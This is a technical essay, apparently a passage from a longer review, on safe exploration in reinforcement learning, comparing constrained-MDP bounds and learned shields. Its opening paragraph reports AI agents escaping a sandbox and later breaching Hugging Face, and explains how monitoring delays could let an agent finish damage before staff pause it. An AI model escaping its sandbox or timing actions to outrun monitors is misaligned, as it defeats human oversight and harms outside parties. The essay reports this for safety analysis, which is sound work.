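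Monitoring, like a backup policy, helps only if there is still time to act. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its newer monitoring system, Business Today reports, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But this was the company's own test, on an incident it already knew about. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that staff have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that could do its damage within an hour might therefore finish before anyone stopped it. Anthropic's newer monitor removes the delay by blocking a suspicious action before it takes effect, but only for attempts that it detects.

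## How much harm learning without a known safe policy causes

When a designer cannot give an agent a demonstration, backup policy, mentor or realistic simulator, the agent will almost certainly exceed a safety limit at some point. Its owner needs to know how often this will happen and by how much. Breaking 50 boxes may be acceptable if a warehouse robot learns a good policy as a result, but breaking 50 million is not.

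Researchers usually study this problem with a constrained MDP, in which every action has a safety cost as well as a reward. The agent learns over K episodes of H steps and returns to a starting state after every episode, whatever happened in it. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most a limit τ, and strictly safe if that cost is below τ. The benchmark for regret is the best safe policy.

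### Ways to count violation

Suppose a robot's episodes have four steps, with a limit of 0.5 per step or 2 per episode. In one episode, the steps cost 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, or 1.2 in total. In the next, each step costs 0.75, or 3 in total. The violation over both episodes depends on the method of counting:

| Method | Violation |
|---|---|
| Per episode, safe episodes cancel unsafe ones | (1.2 − 2) + (3 − 2) = 0.2 |
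| Per episode, no cancelling | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Per step, no cancelling | 0.4 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.4 |

If cancelling is allowed, a third episode with a cost of 1.8 would bring the total to zero. Cancelling makes sense for fuel, since the robot can save in one episode what it wasted in another, but a careful episode does not undo an earlier collision.

Counts of violations per episode also normally use expected costs, as SOOPER's budget does. If the limit is an expected 0.01 crashes per episode, an agent could run 1,000 episodes without violating it and still crash about ten times.

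A promise of zero violation may also cover only the agent's final policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes two goals for this policy. Under relaxed feasibility it may exceed the limit slightly, and under strict feasibility it must not exceed it at all. Neither goal applies to the policies the agent runs while learning, so their violation has to be bounded separately.

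### Learning with a known safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compares an agent that knows a strictly safe policy with one that knows only that such a policy exists. Neither agent knows the transition probabilities, rewards or costs at the start. In earlier algorithms, regret and constraint violation both grew in proportion to √K, where K is the number of episodes. The paper's algorithms keep this rate for regret but reduce total violation to zero if the agent knows a strictly safe policy, and to a constant if it does not.

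Their algorithm for a known safe policy with cost c⁰ is called OptPess-LP. Before each episode, it takes these steps:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. It raises the estimated reward of every action, and also its estimated cost. Both increases are larger for actions the agent has rarely tried.
3. It uses the raised estimates to calculate the cost of the known safe policy. If the result is at or above the midpoint between c⁰ and τ, the agent runs the safe policy.
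4. Otherwise, the agent runs the policy with the highest estimated reward among all those with an estimated cost of at most τ.

The raised rewards attract the agent to unfamiliar actions, while the raised costs keep it away from them until it has enough data. Suppose the limit is 5 and the safe policy costs 4. At first the agent has so little data that it estimates even the safe policy's cost at far above 5, so it runs that policy and learns from the results. Once the estimate falls below 4.5, policies that differ slightly from the safe one also have estimated costs within the limit, and the agent begins to explore.

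Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no policy used in the K episodes exceeds the limit τ. The main term of their regret bound is proportional to √K/(τ − c⁰), so it doubles if the safe policy is only half as far below the limit.

OptPess-LP keeps separate estimates for every state, which is impractical in large environments. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) presents an algorithm with zero violation in every episode for environments that can be described by a weighted sum of features. The agent still needs a known safe policy, but the number of episodes in which it runs that policy grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes, K.

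### Learning when a safe policy only exists

An agent that doesn't know a safe policy has nothing harmless to run while it collects data. For this case, Liu and colleagues propose OptPess-PrimalDual, which attaches a price λ to safety costs. The price starts at zero, and the algorithm takes these steps in each episode:

1. It estimates the environment as before, but lowers the costs of rarely tried actions instead of raising them.
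2. It chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward after deducting the estimated cost, weighted by the current price.
3. It changes the price to max(0, λ + estimated cost + ε − τ), where ε is a safety margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k by episode k.
4. It runs the chosen policy and records the results.

In the first episode, the penalty weight on cost is zero, so the agent pursues reward and ignores safety. The weight rises whenever the estimated cost exceeds τ − ε, which makes the agent more cautious. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the limit in its initial episodes.

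The safety margins keep the total violation bounded. The total error in the cost estimates grows roughly as √K, but the total of the margins grows at the same rate and offsets all but a constant amount of it.

However, this count lets cautious later episodes cancel out harmful early ones, so the bound doesn't limit the number of unsafe episodes. If an agent exceeded the limit by 1 in every odd-numbered episode and stayed 1 below it in every even-numbered one, its total violation would never rise above 1, although half of its episodes would be unsafe.

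The constant can also be enormous. Take a toy task with ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode, a cost limit of 5, a safe policy with a cost of 4, and a 5 per cent probability of failure. The proof controls the violation only once ε has fallen to 0.5, half the gap between the safe policy's cost and the limit. By Liu and colleagues' formula, this takes about 80 billion episodes, and the proof does not rule out the agent exceeding the limit in every one of them. A real agent would probably learn much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

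The agent also needs to know c⁰, the cost of a safe policy it has never seen, so someone must tell it how safe a policy can be. This is much less information than a complete policy, but it is still prior knowledge.

### When safe steps cannot cancel unsafe ones

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) counts violation at every step. Each visit to a state whose cost exceeds the limit adds the excess to the total, and safe steps don't reduce it. This measure suits a robot that must never hit a wall.

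Xiong and colleagues' algorithm, SUCBVI, initially treats every action as safe. As it collects noisy measurements of the costs, it learns which states are unsafe. It also learns to avoid states from which every action might lead to an unsafe one. These closely resemble the supercritical states of Hans and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues write that the agent cannot avoid all violations, because it starts out knowing nothing about its environment.

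If S is the number of states, T the total number of steps and A the number of actions, the violation is at most of order

√(ST) + S²AH²,

ignoring logarithms. The second term comes from surprises. An action may lead to a state that the agent has never seen follow it, and the agent then has no control over the rest of the episode. This can happen at most S²AH times, or 2,000 times in the toy task. Each surprise adds at most 10 to the violation, for a total of 20,000.

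In simulations, SUCBVI's reward approached that of the best policy that avoids all unsafe states. Algorithms that limit violation per episode, including one from Liu and colleagues, instead settled on policies with low expected violation.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on √(ST) in general. If an agent's expected regret is at most T/24 in every environment, its expected violation in some environment is at least of order √(ST). The condition on regret is weak, because any agent whose regret grows more slowly than T eventually meets it.

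The proof uses a branching tree. The agent spends the first third of each episode choosing a path and the rest in the end state it reaches. One end state is safe but gives no reward, while all the others give a reward of 1 per step. In the basic environment, each rewarding end state exceeds the limit by a small amount Δ. For each of these states, there is also a variant of the environment in which that state is exactly at the limit and therefore safe. The best policy in that variant is to go to that state every time.

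An agent that has to do well in every variant must check all the end states. Because the measurements are noisy, it needs about 1/Δ² of them per end state to tell an excess of Δ from no excess. Checking n end states therefore takes about n/Δ² steps, and since each unsafe step adds Δ to the violation, the total is about n/Δ. A smaller excess leads to more total violation because the extra steps needed to detect it outweigh the smaller violation per step.

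Xiong and colleagues choose Δ so that the agent has slightly too little time and visits at least one end state very rarely. It can therefore hardly distinguish the basic environment from the variant in which this state is safe, and it behaves similarly in both. To meet the condition on regret in the variant, the agent must usually spend at least half its episodes away from the unrewarding end state. It therefore has at least about a 6 per cent chance of doing the same in the basic environment, where all those episodes are unsafe.

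With 1,024 end states and ten million steps spent in them, Δ is about 0.005. If half the steps are unsafe, the violation is about 25,000. With 100 times as many steps, Δ is ten times smaller, but the violation is ten times larger.

### Why the two results are compatible

The lower bound is compatible with the constant bound of Liu and colleagues because the two results use different measures of violation. In the tree, each episode begins with zero-cost steps. If the limit applied to the average cost over an episode, these steps would outweigh the small excess later, and no episode would be unsafe.

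The lower bound also uses a different environment for each value of T, and the excess shrinks as T grows. In any one environment, the smallest excess is a fixed number g, and Xiong and colleagues prove that SUCBVI's violation is at most of order S/g + S²AH², ignoring logarithms. So even without cancelling, an agent that keeps learning with SUCBVI in the same environment eventually adds almost nothing to its violation.

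A known safe policy would not remove the lower bound. The unrewarding end state is safe in every version of the tree, so a designer could tell the agent about it in advance and the proof would still hold. The agent lacks a way to judge the other end states without visiting them. A smoothness assumption or a mentor could provide one.

### Finding a safe policy first

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent with several goals, such as speed and low energy use, and one or more safety limits. The paper's main algorithm, CSTRL, needs a known strictly safe policy. If none is known, the agent first searches for one in an estimation phase, during which it ignores its other goals.

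The search is a game between two learning algorithms. One chooses policies that reduce a weighted sum of the safety costs, while the other shifts the weight towards whichever limit the agent is doing worst on. The phase ends when the observed costs are below every limit by a total margin that is unlikely to be due to luck. The agent then mixes all the policies it has tried by picking one at random at the start of an episode, and this mixture is the safe policy for CSTRL.

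With high probability, every policy after the estimation phase is safe. The length of the phase, in episodes, is at most of order

(H⁴S²A + nd²)/ϱ²,

again ignoring logarithms. Here n is the number of limits, and d is the number of steps that each limit covers, either one step or the whole episode. The margin ϱ is the largest amount by which any single policy stays below all the limits at once. The total violation is at most d times the length of the phase.

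For the toy task, with one limit on the whole episode and a margin of 1, the formula gives about two million episodes and a violation of at most 20 million. Halving the margin would quadruple both numbers. Because Li and colleagues do not let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, their bound limits the number of unsafe episodes, which the bound of Liu and colleagues does not do.

An agent may instead know a strictly safe policy but not its cost. It then runs that policy until it has estimated the cost well enough. In the toy task, with ten million episodes in total and a 5 per cent probability of failure, this takes at most about 16,400 episodes, all of them safe. Without a known safe policy, the agent needs a longer search that may cause harm.

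But "safe" still refers to expected costs, and this permits some very risky behaviour. In its first episode, CSTRL chooses at random between the known safe policy and one that picks all its actions at random. In the toy task, it has a one in six chance of choosing the random policy. Even if that policy had the highest possible cost, 10, the expected cost would be

(1/6) × 10 + (5/6) × 4 = 5,

which is exactly the limit. The episode therefore counts as zero violation, although a helicopter pilot would hardly call it safe.

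Li and colleagues also give limits for individual steps, but these apply to the expected cost at each step, not to the state the agent actually enters. The lower bound for the tree does not rule out their result.

### The price in failures

A simpler measure of harm is the number of times an agent tries something unsafe. Castellano, Min and colleagues call this number exposure in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021). In their simplest setting, each action a causes damage with a fixed probability μₐ, and an action is unsafe if this probability is above zero. Their algorithm keeps trying actions and drops each one the first time it causes damage. Safe actions never cause damage, so the algorithm never drops them.

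An unsafe action a causes damage after 1/μₐ tries on average, so the expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/μₐ over all unsafe actions.

Suppose a warehouse robot can grip a box in ten ways. Seven grips are harmless, and the other three break the box in 50, 10 and 1 per cent of attempts. The expected exposure is then at most

1/0.5 + 1/0.1 + 1/0.01 = 2 + 10 + 100 = 112.

If the robot keeps practising, it will break exactly three boxes, one for each bad grip. If it always picks at random among the remaining grips, the bound in the paper implies that it will find all three bad ones within about 1,270 attempts on average. The least dangerous of the three accounts for most of those attempts, because it takes the longest to break a box.

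The number of failures is so low because a single broken box proves that a grip is unsafe, whereas no single measurement proves anything in the tree of Xiong and colleagues. Castellano and colleagues also consider owners who tolerate a low rate of damage. The robot must then see several broken boxes before it can reject a grip, and it may reject some good grips by mistake. To make fewer such mistakes, it needs more attempts with the bad grips. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, had already proved that an agent can keep its total number of unsafe actions constant if it accepts a small loss of good options.

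Damage may also appear only some time after the action that causes it. For MDPs, the 2021 paper gives an algorithm that identifies every unsafe state-action pair in a finite expected number of steps, though the delay affects how much exposure this requires.

The robot can't tell when it has found every bad grip. After 1,270 attempts it may have found three, but there could be a fourth that breaks one box in 100,000. To calculate how long the search should take, the owner has to know how many bad grips there are and how often the least dangerous one causes damage. Castellano and colleagues describe their method as free of prior knowledge and acknowledge that "unsafe events during training are unavoidable".

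### When the first failure is fatal

All these results assume that the agent can continue after a failure. The constrained MDP starts a new episode, and the warehouse robot gets another box. If a box costs 40 euros, the three failures cost 120 euros, which is probably less than an expert would charge to work out the safe grips in advance. A limit on the number of failures is useful here because it lets the owner compare the price of learning with its benefits.

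If the three bad grips were instead control inputs that crash a helicopter, the same algorithm would destroy three helicopters. If the owner has only one helicopter, the two-environment argument applies again.

A stricter limit does not solve the problem. Suppose the owner accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of any crash during 1,000 episodes, which means a limit of about 0.00001 crashes per episode. The margin ϱ can't be larger than the limit, because no policy can have a crash rate below zero. For an environment the size of the toy task, the formula of Li and colleagues then gives an estimation phase of about 20 quadrillion episodes, and the agent may exceed the limit in all of them.

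These formulas are upper bounds, and better algorithms may need far fewer episodes. But even with an ideal statistical method, it takes about 300,000 episodes without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy crashes less than once in 100,000 episodes. An agent that starts without a safe policy would have to collect this evidence with policies that might crash.

With a known safe policy, the agent could at least stay below the limit. In the toy task, however, OptPess-LP would repeat that policy for all 1,000 episodes, because its cost estimates would still be far too uncertain for it to try anything else.

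## Methods that claim to need no prior knowledge

Castellano and colleagues accept that an agent learning without prior knowledge will have failures. Other researchers try to prevent most failures with a safeguard that the agent builds from its own experience. García and Fernández's survey covers such methods, which seems odd given its claim about external knowledge. In risk-directed exploration, for example, the agent uses a learned risk measure to help choose its actions.

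### Steering by a learned measure of risk

One such measure is controllability, which García and Fernández attribute to a 2013 paper by Gehring and Precup. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action a in each state s. After every step, it calculates the error δ, the difference between this estimate and what the step's result suggests the estimate should have been. It then updates the controllability C of the action:

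C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′(|δ| + C(s, a)),

where α′ is a small learning rate. If the errors have an average size of 10, C settles around −10. The agent picks the action with the highest value of Q + wC, where w sets its caution. With w at 1, an action with an estimated return of 20 and typical errors of 10 scores 10. An action with a return of 15 and errors of 1 scores 14, so the agent prefers it.

This can stop an agent from repeatedly choosing actions with erratic results, and García and Fernández report that it worked in the hovering helicopter task. But it can't identify a dangerous action before the agent has tried it. If C starts at 0, updates can never raise it above 0, so an untried action has the best possible controllability. The measure also depends on how unexpected an action's results are, not on how harmful they are. Once an agent has learned that an action always crashes the helicopter,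 it expects the crash, and C rises back towards 0. Only the low estimated return then keeps the agent away from that action.

The survey's other example, by Law (2005), combines an action's expected return with the randomness of its results. The agent has to learn this measure from experience too, which García and Fernández call the main drawback of both methods because neither detects risky situations early in learning. They add that the methods bias exploration without enforcing any limit. The survey is consistent because it claims only that risk-directed exploration reduces accidents.

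*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "exploration risk" for undesirable, insufficiently explored results. According to the paper, an agent with enough knowledge can eliminate such risks. For example, in an environment without randomness, an experienced agent can avoid falling into a hole, but a robot that would not survive its first fall cannot gain that experience by falling.

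### Never making the same mistake twice

An agent that cannot avoid its first accident can still avoid repeating it. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) start their agent with an empty table. Whenever the agent takes a catastrophic action, it records the state and the action in the table, and a shield blocks that action in that state from then on. Their algorithm, ShieldPPO, extends PPO, a standard learning method.

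The method rests on three assumptions:

- The environment has distinct states that the agent can encounter again.
- The agent encounters few enough catastrophic state-action pairs to store them all.
- The agent receives a label that tells it when it has just taken a catastrophic action.

Shperberg and colleagues call the last assumption strong, because the mistake may come long before the damage. If a car needs 40 metres to stop, the mistake has already happened by the time it is 39 metres from a wall. If the table recorded only the last action before the impact, the car would avoid that action next time and still hit the wall. Shperberg and colleagues suggest finding the real mistake by running a simulator backwards from the accident or by having experts investigate, as they do after plane crashes.

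Under these assumptions, an agent makes each catastrophic mistake at most once. In an environment with 20 catastrophic pairs, ten agents with separate tables could have up to 200 accidents, but if they take turns and share a table, the limit is 20. Each entry in the shared table comes from one agent's accident and is external knowledge for the other nine.

Shperberg and colleagues tested ShieldPPO in a simulated grid where lava can appear on tiles at random. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, and stepping into lava brings a penalty of 1,000 and ends the episode. About 94 per cent of episodes have no lava, but there are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements. The agent cannot see the lava. It receives only a code for the current arrangement, so that what it learns in one arrangement doesn't reveal the dangers in another. The rarest arrangements share a code.

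ShieldPPO was the only algorithm that reliably found the best policy, and it never repeated a mistake. Every other algorithm repeated at least one within 200 episodes. However, WCSAC, a method designed to limit risk, had a lower rate of mistakes than ShieldPPO because it learned to hardly move.

In a test with ten agents, those with a shared table found the best policy about ten times faster than those with separate tables, and they made fewer mistakes as a group. In another test, the goal could be in any of three corners. ShieldPPO learned to reach all three after an average of 30,000 steps, while the other algorithms learned to stay where they were. The paper reports mistakes as rates per step, without totals.

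These results support a limited claim. Shperberg and colleagues write that agents without advance knowledge of the catastrophic actions are sure to make mistakes while learning anything useful. The table also helps little against rare dangers, because it can only prevent repeated mistakes and a self-driving car may meet a certain hazard only once.

### Learning from similar mistakes

A shield can prevent some first mistakes if it also blocks actions that resemble earlier mistakes. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm meant to do this "without requiring any prior system knowledge". The algorithm builds a simplified model of the system while the agent learns. If the same sequences of actions have had the same results from two situations, it treats the two situations as one. When an action then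 causes an accident in one of them, the shield also blocks that action in the other, even if the agent has never tried it there.

The algorithm may merge situations that are really different. Waga and colleagues therefore require a long matching sequence as evidence, especially while episodes are short. The shield also permits every action for which the model contains no evidence, since the agent could hardly explore otherwise. As a result, it cannot prevent the first accident of each kind. Waga and colleagues prove only that the shield becomes safe once the agent has collected enough data.

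Waga and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated tasks and trained the agent 30 times in each. The shield reduced the average number of episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven. In a car-racing task, the reduction was about 77 per cent. In a small grid where a robot had to avoid the walls and another robot, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The final policy in that task achieved a safe result in 73 per cent of test episodes, compared with 80 per cent without a shield. The researchers think the shield probably also blocked some useful exploration.

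The method still needs information from its designers, who must write the safety rules and simplify the observations for the shield. The system must also respond predictably to the actions of the agent and its surroundings, so Waga and colleagues removed other randomness from the tasks.

### A shield after a thousand unprotected episodes

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, describe their method, ADVICE, as the first to build a shield for continuous states and actions without any prior knowledge. It works as follows:

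1. The agent explores without protection, for 1,000 episodes in the main experiments. ADVICE labels an action unsafe if it leads directly to a failure, and safe if it leads directly to success or is the first in an episode. It leaves all others unlabelled.
2. A neural network learns to turn each labelled state-action pair into a short list of numbers, so that safe pairs end up close to other safe pairs and far from unsafe ones.
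3. When the agent proposes an action, the shield finds the most similar labelled pairs and permits the action if at least K of them are safe.
4. If it rejects the action, it looks for alternatives that pass the test and picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none passes, the original action goes ahead.

Step 4 shows the difference from a backup policy, since the agent may have no way out when it most needs one.

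K changes with the agent's record. ADVICE compares the recent share of failed episodes with a longer-term share μ, and raises K if the recent share exceeds

μ + √(μ(1 − μ)).

If 10 per cent of episodes have failed over the longer period, the shield becomes more cautious only when more than 40 per cent of recent episodes have failed. An owner who wanted to avoid every accident would want it to react sooner.

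In the experiments, a simulated robot car had to reach a goal, press the right button or drive in circles without hitting obstacles. Bethell and colleagues report that ADVICE had about 50 per cent fewer safety violations than leading alternatives. But their main comparison starts at episode 1,000 and resets every count to zero, so it leaves out the unprotected phase. If ADVICE and a rival each caused 400 crashes in that phase, and ADVICE then caused 200 more and the rival 400 more, ADVICE would have half as many crashes in the main comparison but only 25 per cent fewer overall. The full curves are in an appendix.

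The theory behind ADVICE also depends on the unprotected phase. It bounds the probability that the shield misjudges an action by

exp(−γ²/(2σ²)),

where γ is the distance between the safe and unsafe groups in the network's representation, and σ is the size of the random errors, which the proof assumes to be normally distributed. If the distance is three times the error, the bound is about 1.1 per cent, or 11 misjudged actions in 1,000. Bethell and colleagues show that more varied early data reduce this bound. But an agent collects varied data by exploring widely, which it has to do before it has a shield.

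They also tested a table like that of Shperberg and colleagues, but it never blocked an action because the car almost never returned to exactly the same state. The car's sensors produced about 32 numbers, and 32 numbers between 0 and 1 have more than 10³³ possible combinations even when rounded to one decimal place. A useful shield therefore needed some measure of similarity between states.

### Safety critics and learned models

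Another option is a safety critic, a model that learns from earlier failures to estimate how likely an action is to cause another failure. The agent can then reject actions that are too risky. In Bethell and colleagues' tests, a method called Conservative Safety Critic reduced violations only slightly, which they attribute to a lack of data. A critic needs many failures to become accurate, even though its purpose is to prevent them. Bethell and colleagues object that collecting the data in advance can cause a prohibitive number of violations. They mention an earlier shield that needed about 10,000 episodes before it improved safety, so 1,000 is some progress.

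The more recent *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a shield that learns during training with an "oracle" shield that has full knowledge. In most of the test environments, agents had about as many violations with either shield. Agents without a shield were generally less safe despite a strong penalty for violations, because frequent rewards outweighed the penalty. The learned shield was more cautious than the oracle, so the agent could explore less freely. Matching the oracle is a better result than having fewer violations than other learners, but it does not mean that the agents had no violations.

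Other new methods get their safety from knowledge that the user doesn't have to write down. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one command turns a simulated grid world into a formal model, and software computes the shield from it. The user never has to look at the model. The agent doesn't need accidents to learn where the lava is, because the simulator's code already contains this information. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have experts design a shield that adapts by estimating unknown quantities while it runs. Their framework offers guarantees on the probability of staying safe, but it relies on what the experts know.

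### Robots that can afford to fall

Learning from failure also happens outside simulations. García and Fernández describe a method by Vidal and colleagues in which a person watches a robot learn and presses a button on a wireless joystick when it does something wrong. The person then steers the robot to a suitable position, and it continues learning. The survey counts this as teacher advice, but the person intervenes only after the robot has made a mistake, so the method makes sense only where mistakes do little harm.

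How much damage a fall does depends largely on the robot and its surroundings. If a 12-kilogram robot dog falls 30 centimetres, the impact releases about 35 joules. An 80-kilogram humanoid robot whose centre of mass drops by a metre releases about 785 joules, more than 20 times as much. The dog could probably learn to walk by falling hundreds of times on a soft mat, and its owner would have little reason to pay for demonstrations. The same dog with the same algorithm would be in a high-risk environment at the top of a staircase.

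Successful learning from scratch on such a robot is therefore not evidence against García and Fernández's claim, which covers only high-risk environments. The owner also has to know in advance that falls do little damage. This is external knowledge, although it is much easier to obtain than a safe way of walking.

### What the methods are given

The table compares these methods with two from earlier sections that also claim to need no prior knowledge. The last column shows which meaning of "avoiding accidents" each method addresses.

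| Method | Said to be unnecessary | Supplied all the same | Failures in training | Meaning of "avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability (Gehring and Precup) | External knowledge, in the survey's classification | Rewards that reflect failures; further attempts | No count in the survey | Few accidents |
| ShieldPPO (Shperberg and colleagues) | Knowing the catastrophic actions in advance | A label for every catastrophic action; recurring states; new episodes | At most one per catastrophic state-action pair | Few accidents |
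| Dynamic shielding (Waga and colleagues) | Prior knowledge of the system | Safety rules; simplified observations; new episodes | 5,623 episodes in the grid world, against 6,996 without a shield | Few accidents |
| ADVICE (Bethell and colleagues) | Any prior knowledge, including a cost signal | End states marked as success or failure; sensors that tell obstacles from goals; new episodes | About half as many as rivals, after 1,000 unprotected episodes | Few accidents |
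| Conservative Safety Critic | Prior knowledge, in Bethell and colleagues' classification | A cost for each collision; new episodes | Slightly fewer than without protection | Few accidents |
| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | A ready-made model | A definition of a violation | About as many as with an oracle shield in most environments | Few accidents |
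| Dropping harmful actions (Castellano and colleagues) | Prior knowledge | Visible damage; a replacement after each failure | One per unsafe action in the simplest setting | Few accidents |
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | Prior knowledge | A mentor; a learnable class of policies; a measure of distance | Risk only slightly above the mentor's | Probably no accident at all |

None of these methods refutes the claim. All but one aim to reduce the number of accidents, and most can do so only because the agent gets another attempt after each failure. The exception, by Plaut and colleagues, can keep the risk of any accident low, but it uses a mentor.

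ADVICE also shows how much information a standard test environment can contain. The car has a separate set of sensor readings for each type of object, so its readings for obstacles and goals differ before it has hit anything. It can also detect obstacles up to three metres away. The shield could not recognise a danger that gave no such warning. Bethell and colleagues write in their abstract that training without prior knowledge in unknown environments "unavoidably yields significant safety risks", which is close to the claim that safe exploration requires prior knowledge.

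### The best case for a refutation

Waga and colleagues' shield can block a dangerous action that the agent has never tried. A critic could argue that an agent might therefore learn about serious accidents from harmless ones. Suppose a warehouse robot starts out slowly and bumps into shelves at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres per second. It measures a stronger jolt each time and predicts that a collision at 2 metres per second would be disastrous, so it slows down near shelves and never has a serious accident. All its data came from its own interaction with the warehouse, without a demonstration, a model or a mentor.

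This could happen, so an agent without task-specific help doesn't always have a serious accident. But the robot was safe only because it started slowly and light bumps were harmless. In another warehouse, the first light bump might knock over a container of acid. Until that bump, the robot cannot tell the two warehouses apart. Its owner can rely on the method only after ruling out the second warehouse, which takes knowledge the robot doesn't have.

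The critic could reply that this defines prior knowledge too broadly. Treating similar situations alike is a general habit of learning, and Bethell and colleagues use the same kind of network in every task without giving it the obstacles' locations. If only facts about the particular task count as prior knowledge, an agent with good general habits can sometimes stay safe without prior knowledge. Under García and Fernández's wider definition, the owner's reason for trusting a general habit in a particular warehouse counts as prior knowledge, though the habit alone does not.
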